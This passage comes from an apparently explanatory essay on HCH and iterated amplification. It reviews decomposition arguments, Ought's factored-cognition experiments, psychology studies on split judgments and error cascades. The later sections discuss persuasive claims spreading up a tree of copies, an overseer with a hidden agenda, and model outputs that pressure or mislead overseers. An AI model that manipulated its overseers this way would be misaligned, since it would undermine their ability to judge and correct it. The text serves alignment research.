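Wei Dai also concluded that if the overseer understands everything a model does, training the model amounts to programming it by hand through many small adjustments. He didn't expect this to compete with less constrained ways of building AI, but he asked others to tell him if the analogy was wrong.

### One piece that won't split

If a hard problem contains even one step like Ramanujan's, the rest of the tree may be useless. Wentworth raised this problem for using decomposition to align AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 50 parts that all need splitting, and people have a 95 per cent chance of finding a good split for each. If the chances are independent, people will find good splits for all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time.

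In reply, someone suggested that trading real-world examples for and against decomposition was endless and uninteresting. They preferred to discuss how researchers should update on new results, for instance by registering predictions before an experiment. Wentworth answered that the existing world offers far more evidence than experiments do, at far lower cost. He thought the question was already settled if people can keep finding problems that nobody can split.

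Another participant noted that large companies almost by definition work on problems that divide well, because otherwise they would have no reason to hire so many people. We can conclude from these companies that some problems can be split, but not how many. Wentworth was much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than about splitting any that involve the real world.

His argument also assumes that the unsplittable part is too large for one copy to handle and that no other route leads to the answer. A question that nobody can split does no harm if somebody can answer it in an hour. A tree could also still succeed after some approaches failed if it had several independent ways to reach the same conclusion. The 8 per cent figure applies to a plan with no alternatives, and real problems probably vary a great deal in whether they offer any.

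### Whether one person also thinks by splitting

In *Intuition*, Harth argues that Ramanujan's flashes of insight weren't a special kind of thinking. When you catch a ball, your brain must do something that approximates the physics of its flight, but you aren't aware of any calculation. The same is true when you read a simple multiplication and the answer comes to mind. Nobody calls either of these intuition, because catching a ball doesn't seem to need an explanation and you could easily prove the multiplication. Harth concludes that "intuition" is just what people say when they can't explain a result afterwards.

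Harth uses another researcher's term, *primitives*, for the mental steps that people perform without being aware of how they do them. In his view, everyone's thinking consists of primitives, and Ramanujan had some unusually powerful ones. Most people have no single primitive for multiplying 12 by 17, so they work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. People also split less tidy problems. Someone who wants a Christmas present for a friend may ask what her hobbies are, then what kinds of gift she wouldn't choose better herself, and then what she has complained about lately. Harth therefore answers the argument from insight by saying that a person who thinks alone for a long time also splits problems, so splitting can't be what makes a tree weaker.

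This doesn't make Harth optimistic about HCH. Nobody can split a primitive, so a tree is limited to the primitives its person already has, plus any new ones that person can acquire with its help. People usually acquire them through talent and long experience. Harth doubts that mastering a field literally takes the popular figure of 10,000 hours, but even a hundredth of that is far more than any copy gets. Choosing an expert as H gives the tree a better starting set, but the tree still can't extend it much.

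Harth then compares a copy at the top of a tree, who has one hour, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. One difference is that the lone thinker can ask and answer millions of questions in turn, basing each on everything learned so far. The copy has time to ask only a few questions but gets much better answers.

How much this matters depends on how much each answer helps. Harth doesn't think every answer brings the copy a fixed fraction of the way to the goal, because the same number of questions would then be enough for any problem, which he finds absurd. Learning what "nilpotent" means helps a little with an exercise about nilpotent operators, but learning the smallest proven gap between prime numbers hardly helps with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He thinks an answer helps more the better someone already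 understands the problem, since understanding leads to better questions. In the simplest model, each answer increases understanding by a fraction c, so after t questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that c is one half and the copy has time for 20 questions. Its understanding then grows about 3,300-fold. The lone thinker has only a few seconds per question and might gain a thousandth as much from each. He or she would still catch up after about 16,000 questions, and could then keep going. If a problem needs more than a 3,300-fold gain, no copy in the tree can solve it, even with perfect answers from all the others.

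A copy could ask another copy what to ask next. Harth doubts that this gets around the limit, because finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem. He cites two of the earliest drafts of his own series, which answered the wrong questions. He realized this only by writing them.

The other difference Harth describes is that copies have to put everything into words. A copy may discover something more important to the overall problem than the question it received, but the person above sees only the answer to that question. A main concept in his series began as a footnote, and a copy reporting back briefly might have left it out. He thinks the pointers in strong HCH help with missing context but not with the other problems.

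The need to put things into words seems to be the more basic limit. If a copy could write down everything it had understood after an hour, a new copy could continue from the same point, and the chain could switch between asking and answering as often as the lone thinker does. Ought's taxonomy includes this kind of arrangement, in which each worker leaves notes for the next. How well it works depends on how much of one person's understanding another can get from notes.

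One reviewer agreed with most of Harth's analysis but not with his decision to rule out brute force. Iterated amplification is meant to approximate enormous trees. A tree that doubles at every level has about 10³⁰ people after 100 levels, and with perfect distillation, 99 rounds of training would be enough to approximate it. The reviewer thought that reasoning on this scale wouldn't look much like one person's thinking, and that trying huge numbers of possibilities might be feasible. This is a good reply on capability but less reassuring about safety, since Christiano was particularly worried about persuasive answers in trees that search through huge numbers of candidates.

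### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought tested how well people can continue each other's unfinished thinking. Project lead Ben Goldhaber had programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both an idea and a working program. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not yet seen any of the work.

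The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. (At the end of 2018, Ought put the totals at 98 people and 47 hours.) Some of the failures were close. After 13 attempts at the problem "A Scoop of Blancmange", the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress over almost seven hours. But one line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake remained through to the last player because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a complicated program.

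A participant later recalled ten-page documents with no clear next step, some of which took the full ten minutes to read. Players made the most progress when the notes included an exact next step. For one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The hypothesis requires self-contained tasks like this one.

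Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They wrote "probably" because they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Practice might have helped, and some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. One player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, so many chains may have ended too soon. In relay, unlike in HCH, everyone also sees the original problem and inherits one shared document. Relay tested how well players passed on notes, but it didn't require them to split a problem into questions that others could answer independently.

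### Reading comprehension in a tree

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in late 2018 in which people worked on a tree of questions and subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or ask subquestions.

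Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few within the session. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and felt confident that participants could learn to do so reliably. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and Ought suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the really difficult part.

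SAT questions are a weak test of the hypothesis, since any participant could have answered them alone. The slowdown matters less for a trained model, which never runs the tree, but it made experiments on harder questions impractical. Ought tried to save time by letting some people, called *oracles*, see all the background and directly answer the subquestions that were clearly easy to split.

In March 2019 Ought began having people split up the job of judging someone else's answer, rather than the task of producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting any interesting task had required extremely large trees. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and if an expert or an AI can already produce good answers, there is no need for a tree that produces them again. The change also fits Zhu's view that small steps are better for verifying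 Ramanujan's theorems than for finding them.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, another judge chose between the two experts' replies in the same way, and so on, until a judge decided without asking any questions.

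These trees also grew too large. An extreme one had 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and after more than two months it still hadn't reached a decision at the top. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies through practice, but the ones they found mostly depended on the particular rules and on music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on devising strategies, preferably people with some background in probability and logic. This fits Saunders's view that experts should work out in advance how to split questions. As of October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably.

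### Checking an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the next experiment, in which Ought simplified the task and had the experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

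Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if all of its steps did. For comparison, other judges saw either the claim with no evidence or a shorter argument with quotes but no subclaims. Ought collected 2,722 judgments for 49 claims, 24 of them true.

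| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Accepted claims that were true | 2 of 2 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| True claims that judges accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51 per cent of the time, so 69 per cent is a modest improvement. The judges rarely accepted a false claim, which was Ought's priority, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought said its results don't show whether the longer arguments were significantly better than the shorter ones. Some judges of the longer arguments also got more text to read.

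The figures depend heavily on how Ought combined the ratings. It took a chosen percentile of the judges' ratings for each step and required it to exceed a minimum. For the longer arguments, this meant roughly that even the most skeptical judge had to rate every step at 23 per cent or higher. Ought chose the percentile and the minimum after seeing the data, separately for each column. If it had used the median rating and required 75 per cent, the longer arguments would have produced correct verdicts only 55 per cent of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and few combinations of percentile and minimum worked well.

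The mistakes help show what gets lost when people split a text. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the less favorable cut-offs, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quote could not show that evidence was missing.

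True claims often failed because the evidence was spread across too many sentences. In one review, a paragraph about the heroine's miserable day shows that the critic likes the film, although no single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees to help with this, and wanted to let people object in their own words.

The experiment gave the method some advantages. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they had instructions to choose claims that suited an argument of this size. They had also read the whole review, so the experiment tested whether people can check a split someone else made. In HCH, people who haven't seen the whole problem have to make the split themselves.

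Harth proposed a test of that harder ability. People who don't know a subject would get at most 30 minutes each and have to solve the equivalent of the hardest exercise in a textbook on it, using something like strong HCH. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought wouldn't manage to demonstrate this, up from the 50 to 60 per cent he would have given before writing his series. The reviewer who had defended brute force didn't expect a small group to manage it either, at least without extra tricks such as automating some of the steps. The reviewer thought that Ought had looked for experiments whose success would support a safety argument, and that a failure wouldn't show that the hypothesis is false.

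Ought's list of results contains no such demonstration. The list's latest dated experiment with people, the one with film reviews, is from January 2020. The two later entries, both from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for programs that split work between language models.

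## Whether a person's judgment changes when a question is split

Even when people can split a question, splitting it may change their answer. Suppose the city wants to know how likely the tunnel in its first transit design is to run over budget. Looking at the whole question, H says 30 per cent. If H splits it instead, four copies each take one problem (bad ground, land prices, a design change or a contractor's bankruptcy) and estimate the chance that it will be the first to push the project over budget. Each copy says 15 per cent. Only one problem can come first, so the top copy adds the figures and reports 60 per cent.

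paulfchristiano offered HCH as a specification of a person's enlightened judgment, but both figures are H's judgment. The definition does pick one of them, because the answer is whatever H would say, and an H who splits the question says 60. However, H might have split it by section of tunnel and arrived at 45. H's habits, or the way somebody worded the question, then determine which answer counts as enlightened. How far a person's answer stays the same under such changes is their *stability of judgment*.

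Psychologists have studied whether splitting a question changes a person's judgment since the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to AI. Their participants did short tasks with one level of splitting, and the researchers nearly always chose how to split the question. HCH has many levels and gives each copy an hour or a day, so applying these results to it requires extrapolation.

### Parts that seem likelier than the whole

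A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree and others saw a version with several branches removed. Both groups estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged in each branch.

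If the missing branches account for 40 breakdowns (an invented figure), people who see the shorter tree should add 40 to "all other problems". Both students and experienced mechanics added too few. People also gave the same faults more weight when the researchers presented them as two branches instead of one.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), a later study, tested three explanations for the missing breakdowns. People may not think of causes they can't see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the diagram to list everything important. The study identifies the first as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and the second as adding to that threat. Both could affect a tree of copies. A copy who sees only the question about bankruptcy isn't thinking about bad ground, and two copies may both count a contractor who goes bankrupt because of bad ground.

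Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some *support* s(A), the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People generally judge "homicide" to be no more likely than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", and often less likely, although both describe the same deaths. When they judge the two kinds separately, the probabilities may add up to still more. Spelling out what a description includes is called *unpacking*, and it tends to make the event seem more likely.

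Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. They told participants one course that each of several university students had taken, and that each student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants then judged the probability of each major separately. The researchers mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make the figures add up. The four probabilities should total 1, but only 7 of the 115 participants gave probabilities totalling 1 or less. Other researchers had found the same excess in judgments by physicians and options traders.

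According to the theory, "not economics" gets only a fraction w of the support that the other three majors would get one by one. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w shrinks as the evidence for economics grows, because people who have a good case for one option look less carefully at the rest:

w = 1 − b·s(A).

If b = 0.1 and each major has a support of 2 (invented values), then w is 0.8, the three rivals together get 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and each major gets a probability of 2/6.8, or about 0.29. The total is 1.18. If new evidence raises the support for every major to 5, w falls to 0.5, each major gets 5/12.5 = 0.4, and the total rises to 1.6. All four majors now seem more likely, even though the evidence favored none of them over the others. Koehler and colleagues found this pattern, with higher totals for students who had taken statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors,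 than for students who had taken physics or French literature. More research could therefore make a tree's answers less consistent if the copies' findings fit every option.

A copy who receives four probabilities that total 1.6 can divide each of them by 1.6. That works for the majors, because exactly one of them must be right, but not for the tunnel, because nobody knows what the four risks should add up to. A standard discount wouldn't be reliable either. Support theory predicts that the probabilities of two options will total exactly 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

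### Giving reasons for a preference

HCH depends most heavily on the person for questions of value, and some evidence suggests that analysis makes people's preferences worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

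Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises do harm in different ways. Analyzing reasons can direct attention to criteria that matter little. A student might favor a jam because it spreads easily, since that is easier to put into words than its taste. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. The second effect is more worrying for HCH. If twenty copies each rate transit plans on a different attribute, most plans will do well on some attributes and badly on others. A fault that would lead someone looking at the whole plan to reject it then counts as only one low rating out of twenty.

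Experts are questionable judges of which jam a student should like, although they may be better judges of courses. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also conceded that the attitudes people form by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but argued that the change in attitude can still do harm, because people often make satisfactory choices when left to themselves. A supporter of HCH could add that a decision about public transit, unlike one about jam, ought to rest on reasons people can state. That seems right for costs and waiting times, but less clearly so for whether a neighborhood would still be a pleasant place to live, since much of what people know about that may be as hard to put into words as the taste of jam.

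### Quantities that people estimate better in pieces

The best evidence for splitting comes from quantities with a known answer. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate up to five such quantities. One was the number of packs of Polaroid color film that people in the United States used in 1970. About half the students estimated it directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was color. Simple arithmetic then gave an estimate of the number of packs.

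In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the split version was significantly more accurate in nine and less accurate in only one. When students estimated how much tobacco the country produced in a year, 64 per cent of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the split ones. Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about, and helped little or not at all on the number of American families. Students who got the direct version were free to split the problem themselves, but few wrote down any calculations.

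In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed this study and a later one and found the same pattern in both. In the later study, splitting the question reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to 3 for six very large and uncertain numbers. For five numbers that were more ordinary, it increased the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment, in which 280 people estimated ten quantities either directly or in pieces. In the table, an error of 2 means that the typical estimate was twice or half the correct figure.

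| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, whole | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
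| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers, though the gains for shoes and pants could easily be due to chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four small numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong attribute this to how hard the parts are to estimate. Splitting should help if people can estimate each part better than the whole, and if their errors don't all go in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. For Argentine immigration, the parts were as uncertain as the whole, and one of them was the US population, which the typical participant got wrong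 by a factor of about two.

The estimates also differ from the jams in how the parts combine. Whoever wrote the Polaroid questions knew that multiplying the parts would give the whole. Nobody has a formula for turning taste, color and texture into how much someone should like a jam, so the person has to judge how to weigh them, and that judgment can be wrong even if every part is right. The tunnel is a mixed case because adding the four risks is correct, but each risk may be as hard to judge as the chance of an overrun.

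Splitting therefore seems to work best when people have no intuition about the whole question, know more about its parts and have a reliable rule for combining them. Much of the work in the transit tree meets these conditions, such as estimating construction costs or passenger numbers, but choosing between commuters and outlying districts does not.

In almost all of these comparisons, the researchers had done the splitting. Armstrong and colleagues also had 11 students split two of the problems themselves. These students gave worse answers than 11 others who received a ready-made split, though the differences weren't significant with groups this small. This comparison comes closest to what H has to do in HCH, and it gives slight support to Saunders's idea that specialists should work out the splits in advance.

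### Four likely steps

Splitting can also change the answer when every part is right. Suppose the case for the first transit design depends on four claims: the ground is sound, the city can borrow cheaply, enough commuters will switch from driving, and the trains will arrive on time from the manufacturer. Each is 90 per cent likely, independently of the others. Four copies check one claim each and, being fairly sure, reply "yes". The copy at the top reads four yeses and recommends the design. But the chance that all four claims are true is only

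0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66 per cent. If H is only willing to assert things that are at least 80 per cent likely, each of the four copies met that standard, but the recommendation doesn't.

The copies could report "90 per cent" instead of "yes", and the top copy could multiply the figures, but this gives the right answer only if the claims are independent. If they tend to fail together, the chance that all four hold could be as high as 90 per cent, and if no two ever fail together, it is 60 per cent. A copy who has seen only one claim can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Ought's pass mark for the film-review arguments had the same weakness as the four yeses, because it didn't rise with the number of steps.

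Suppose H looks at the whole argument and puts the conclusion at 85 per cent. This is inconsistent with four independent claims at 90 per cent, so H has to change something. But as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out, probability theory restricts how a person's probabilities relate to each other and doesn't determine what they are. H could lower the conclusion to 66 per cent, the answer H got by splitting, or raise each of the claims to about 96 per cent, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the first.

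### Three copies and a vote

So far the copies have all worked on different questions. A tree may also ask several copies the same question, and they may disagree. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) studied groups that vote on connected statements. Suppose a city should build a design only if the tunnel will stay within budget and enough passengers will use the line, and three people vote as follows:

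| | Within budget? | Enough passengers? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee the group a consistent verdict on every statement if it allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats all statements alike.

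In HCH, the three voters would be copies of H. Perfect copies who see the same material give the same answer, apart from any randomness in how H thinks, so a lasting disagreement means they have seen different evidence. Perhaps the second copy has read a survey of how residents travel, and the third has read a geologist's report on the tunnel route. The first two then expect the tunnel to stay within budget only because they haven't read the report. Counting their votes against the third copy's would treat their ignorance of the report as evidence against it.

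Members of a city council may still disagree after all hearing the same evidence, and a vote is a fair way to settle that. Copies of one person don't need a vote, because they can give both documents to a single copy, who may well reject both premises. List and Pettit's result therefore matters much less for copies of one person than for a council.

It matters more when the evidence is too long for any one copy to read, which is the situation HCH is meant for. The top copy then has to rely on reports, and the result may depend on whether those reports cover the premises or the conclusion. Reporting probabilities makes the difference smaller. If "yes" in the table stands for 0.9 and "no" for 0.3, and the premises are independent, each premise averages 0.7 and the probability that both are true is 0.49. If the copies work out the conclusion themselves, they get 0.81, 0.27 and 0.27, which average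 0.45. The two results differ by only four percentage points, and neither supports building the tunnel.

### Which answer is the person's own

Defenders of HCH can reply that H should ask important questions in several ways and reconcile the answers. This would at least show H when the answers conflict, but people don't seem to resolve such conflicts very well. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an earlier study in which people who had estimated a quantity by two different methods tended to settle on a value between the two estimates.

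The errors in the table show how this could reduce accuracy. The correct figure for car accidents is 24.1 million a year. Someone with the typical error might estimate 260,000 when judging the whole and 13 million when working in pieces. The average, 6.6 million, is much better than the first estimate but worse than the second, which is twice as large. For Argentine immigrants, the two estimates might be 13,700 and 131,000. Their average of about 72,000 is 26 times the correct figure, so this person would have done better not to split the question.

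H would need to know which estimate to trust, and feeling ignorant about a topic isn't enough to decide that. Participants who estimated each quantity as a whole rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration and of the world's wheat harvest almost the same, at about 2.2 out of 10. Splitting the question reduced the error for wheat by a factor of more than six but increased the error for immigration almost tenfold. Confidence in the finished answer was no better a guide. People who estimated in pieces gave themselves, on average, a 33 per cent chance of being within a tenth of the correct answer, but 9 per cent of their answers were that close. For people who estimated the whole, the figures were 39 and 11 per cent.

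MacGregor and Armstrong recommend first testing a question on a group of people, to see whether their estimates vary more for the whole question or for its parts. Copies of H can't replace that group, because their estimates would hardly vary. The developers would have to run such tests with different people before H starts work, and record the results as rules about when to split a question.

Training might achieve more. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, although they still didn't fully correct for the missing branches. The mechanics, physicians and options traders made the usual mistakes despite plenty of experience. But that experience was in their own fields, so these results don't show what practice in splitting questions would do.

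Some of the remedies are easy to teach. H can pass on probabilities instead of verdicts and check that exclusive options add up to 1. H can also ask how many of 100 similar projects would have a given outcome, since Tversky and Koehler found the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies. These remedies help much less with preferences, where there is no total to check.

A bolder reply is that the split answer should count as H's own because it is better considered. This is sometimes plausible. A longer list of risks may remind H of real dangers that H didn't think of when asked the whole question, and the split answers about wheat and car accidents were much closer to the truth. But the Argentine immigration case shows that this reply doesn't hold in general.

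It also assumes that there is only one split answer. Dividing the battery branch of the fault tree in two makes battery faults seem more common to H, and dividing the fuel branch instead does the same for fuel faults. These can't both be H's better judgment. On a question of fact, H can find out later which split came closest and use it again, but on a question of value, H can only decide on reflection which split to endorse. The answer H gets from the endorsed split may be the most reasonable meaning of "the person's own answer", but which split H endorses could also depend on whether H considers that choice whole or in parts.

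## How errors and persuasive claims pass up the tree

Even a careful person makes mistakes, and in a tree of copies one person's mistake becomes another's evidence. Take a tree in which every copy asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the top. It has

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

nodes. If each copy errs 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right with probability 0.99¹²¹, or about 30 per cent.

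The second assumption is pessimistic, because a copy who reads that a tunnel will cost forty dollars will probably ask again, and some errors don't affect the conclusion. But a tree of 121 nodes is very small. A tree with ten levels below the top has 88,573 nodes, and the chance that none of them errs is practically zero.

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is repetition. Suppose three copies answer each question and the majority decides. A node now fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

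3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The 121-node tree is then right about 96 per cent of the time. The larger tree needs only a little more repetition. If each node uses three groups of three copies, with a majority vote within each group and then among the groups, a node fails less than once in three million questions, and all 88,573 nodes are right about 98 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on the copies making different mistakes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), a paper on combining the verdicts of several experts, lists two common assumptions and describes only one as truly restrictive, that the experts err independently. Copies of one person fit this assumption poorly, since they tend to fall for the same arguments. If they always err together, the tree's accuracy falls back to 30 per cent. Even partial overlap lowers it considerably. If one mistake in ten affects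 all three copies and the rest are independent, the tree is right about 86 per cent of the time. If half of the mistakes are shared, it is right 54 per cent of the time.

### Making each round more reliable

Iterated amplification has a similar problem between rounds of training. Suppose H relies on ten answers from X, each with a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and one harmful answer is enough to make the team's answer harmful. The team then gives a harmful answer almost 10 per cent of the time. If X learns to do exactly as well as the team, the next team gives a harmful answer 63 per cent of the time, and the one after that nearly always does.

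In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy for this that he called *reliability amplification*. Between rounds, developers would add a step that reduces the failure rate by more than the previous round raised it. Three copies of an agent talk for a while, and each suggests an action. Each then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent goes bad with a small probability ε, two of the three go bad with a probability of only about 3ε², which developers can mostly ignore. If only one does, the other two have to recognize a good suggestion more often than chance.

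This is harder than taking a majority vote on a sum, because there may be many good answers. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree on any of them, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. Plans with several steps are harder still. Three honest agents may each suggest the first step of a different plan, and once the system picks a step, it depends on the only agent who knows how to continue. The agents would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

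The vote also requires agents of roughly equal ability. A bad agent who is no smarter than the others can do little harm, but a much smarter one could use its influence to favor suggestions with faults too subtle for the others to notice. Criticizing one another also takes time that the agents could otherwise spend on the question. Christiano therefore expected each such step to reduce capability somewhat, and hoped that amplification would gain more than the step lost. He thought this was plausible but far from certain. If amplification didn't gain enough, he wrote, cascading errors could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful agent from weak ones.

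A commenter noticed that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If a particular question misleads each copy 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time, so voting makes an error more likely. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, and in *Universality and security amplification* he proposed addressing it by limiting what the overseer sees.

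He also pointed out that training on approval gives some protection against an overseer's occasional errors. An overseer who gives a wrong score 1 per cent of the time changes an action's average score by only about 0.01, so a system that maximizes this average should still avoid very bad actions. An imitator lacks this protection because it learns to reproduce the errors.

### Claims that are good at getting passed on

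Wentworth worries that a persuasive claim could spread up the tree even if no one fails at random, as these calculations assume. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument to back this up. Most replies like this will go no further. But if the argument persuades people to repeat it, each copy above will repeat it, whether or not the claim is true.

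A very large tree will produce many such messages, but each copy can report only so much, so the messages compete to be passed up. According to Wentworth, those that reach the top may be extremely persuasive because they were selected from so many. This can happen even if every copy is well-intentioned, because the selection depends on which messages the copies repeat.

Suppose each copy reads three reports and passes on the gist of one. In this invented example, a sound but dull finding has a one in three chance of being passed on at each level, and an alarming claim has a nine in ten chance. After four levels, the alarming claim is about 53 times as likely to reach the top as any particular dull finding. After ten levels, it is about 20,000 times as likely. Larger trees also start with more alarming claims. If one copy in a hundred on the bottom level writes one, a tree with 81 such copies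 has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one, while a tree with 59,049 will contain about 590.

In a well-run tree, a copy who asked about interest rates would discard a message about an emergency as irrelevant. But relevant answers can also spread for bad reasons. For example, a copy who reflexively hides evidence against their own answer makes it look stronger and more worth repeating. Where copies can run tests and exchange several messages, Wentworth expects them to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and to tend to blame someone else's subquestion when a prediction fails. The copies who do this successfully will have more influence on the result.

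One participant in the discussion thought HCH was vulnerable to this mainly because it so rarely checks its ideas against the world. He asked about a variant in which the people work in a laboratory and can run experiments on a good share of the subquestions. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that variant. He didn't consider experiments essential, since people's existing knowledge of the world contains far more information than any single experiment. But he thought that without experiments, copies of himself would have to spend a huge part of their effort on keeping their ideas consistent with reality.

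He was less sure what those copies would do, but guessed that they would politely refuse to take part in anything like HCH. If they could instead organize themselves as a society, with small teams, online forums and rewards for solving problems, he expected them to watch for persuasive nonsense and probably cope. He distrusted this guess because most people believe that an organization of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and he thought most of them were wrong.

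Experiments also can't settle questions about values. A test boring can show whether the ground under a tunnel is sound, but no test can show how much weight the outlying districts deserve. Persuasive claims about values therefore face fewer obstacles on the way up the tree than claims that can be tested.

In a separate exchange, Christiano responded to a related worry, that the motives of the people who play H could make HCH unsafe. He said that in practice H would be a group of workers and researchers who discuss difficult cases, not an isolated individual, and that they would notice if a model kept producing answers that put pressure on them. He added that H would make few decisions about values directly.

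He accepted that H's errors may be systematic and sometimes worse than random. But he thought most of them wouldn't contribute to large-scale purposeful behavior within HCH, and that errors can make the answers much worse before they turn the system against its user.

The other person answered that if H commands enormous resources, a direct answer to the question will often not be the most beneficial thing H could say. An H who would like to say the more beneficial thing, and answers directly only to stay on the project, would be unsafe for an AI to learn from.

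Christiano's reply is a good answer to the fear that small human failings add up to a hidden agenda, but not to the case of an H who already has one. It is also a weaker answer to Wentworth, because a tree with no agenda could still report whatever messages its members found hardest to resist repeating. Christiano said the more important question was whether answers optimized by machine learning could lead H to behave badly, and on that question he and Wentworth seem to have much the same worry.

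### Flaws that nobody can find

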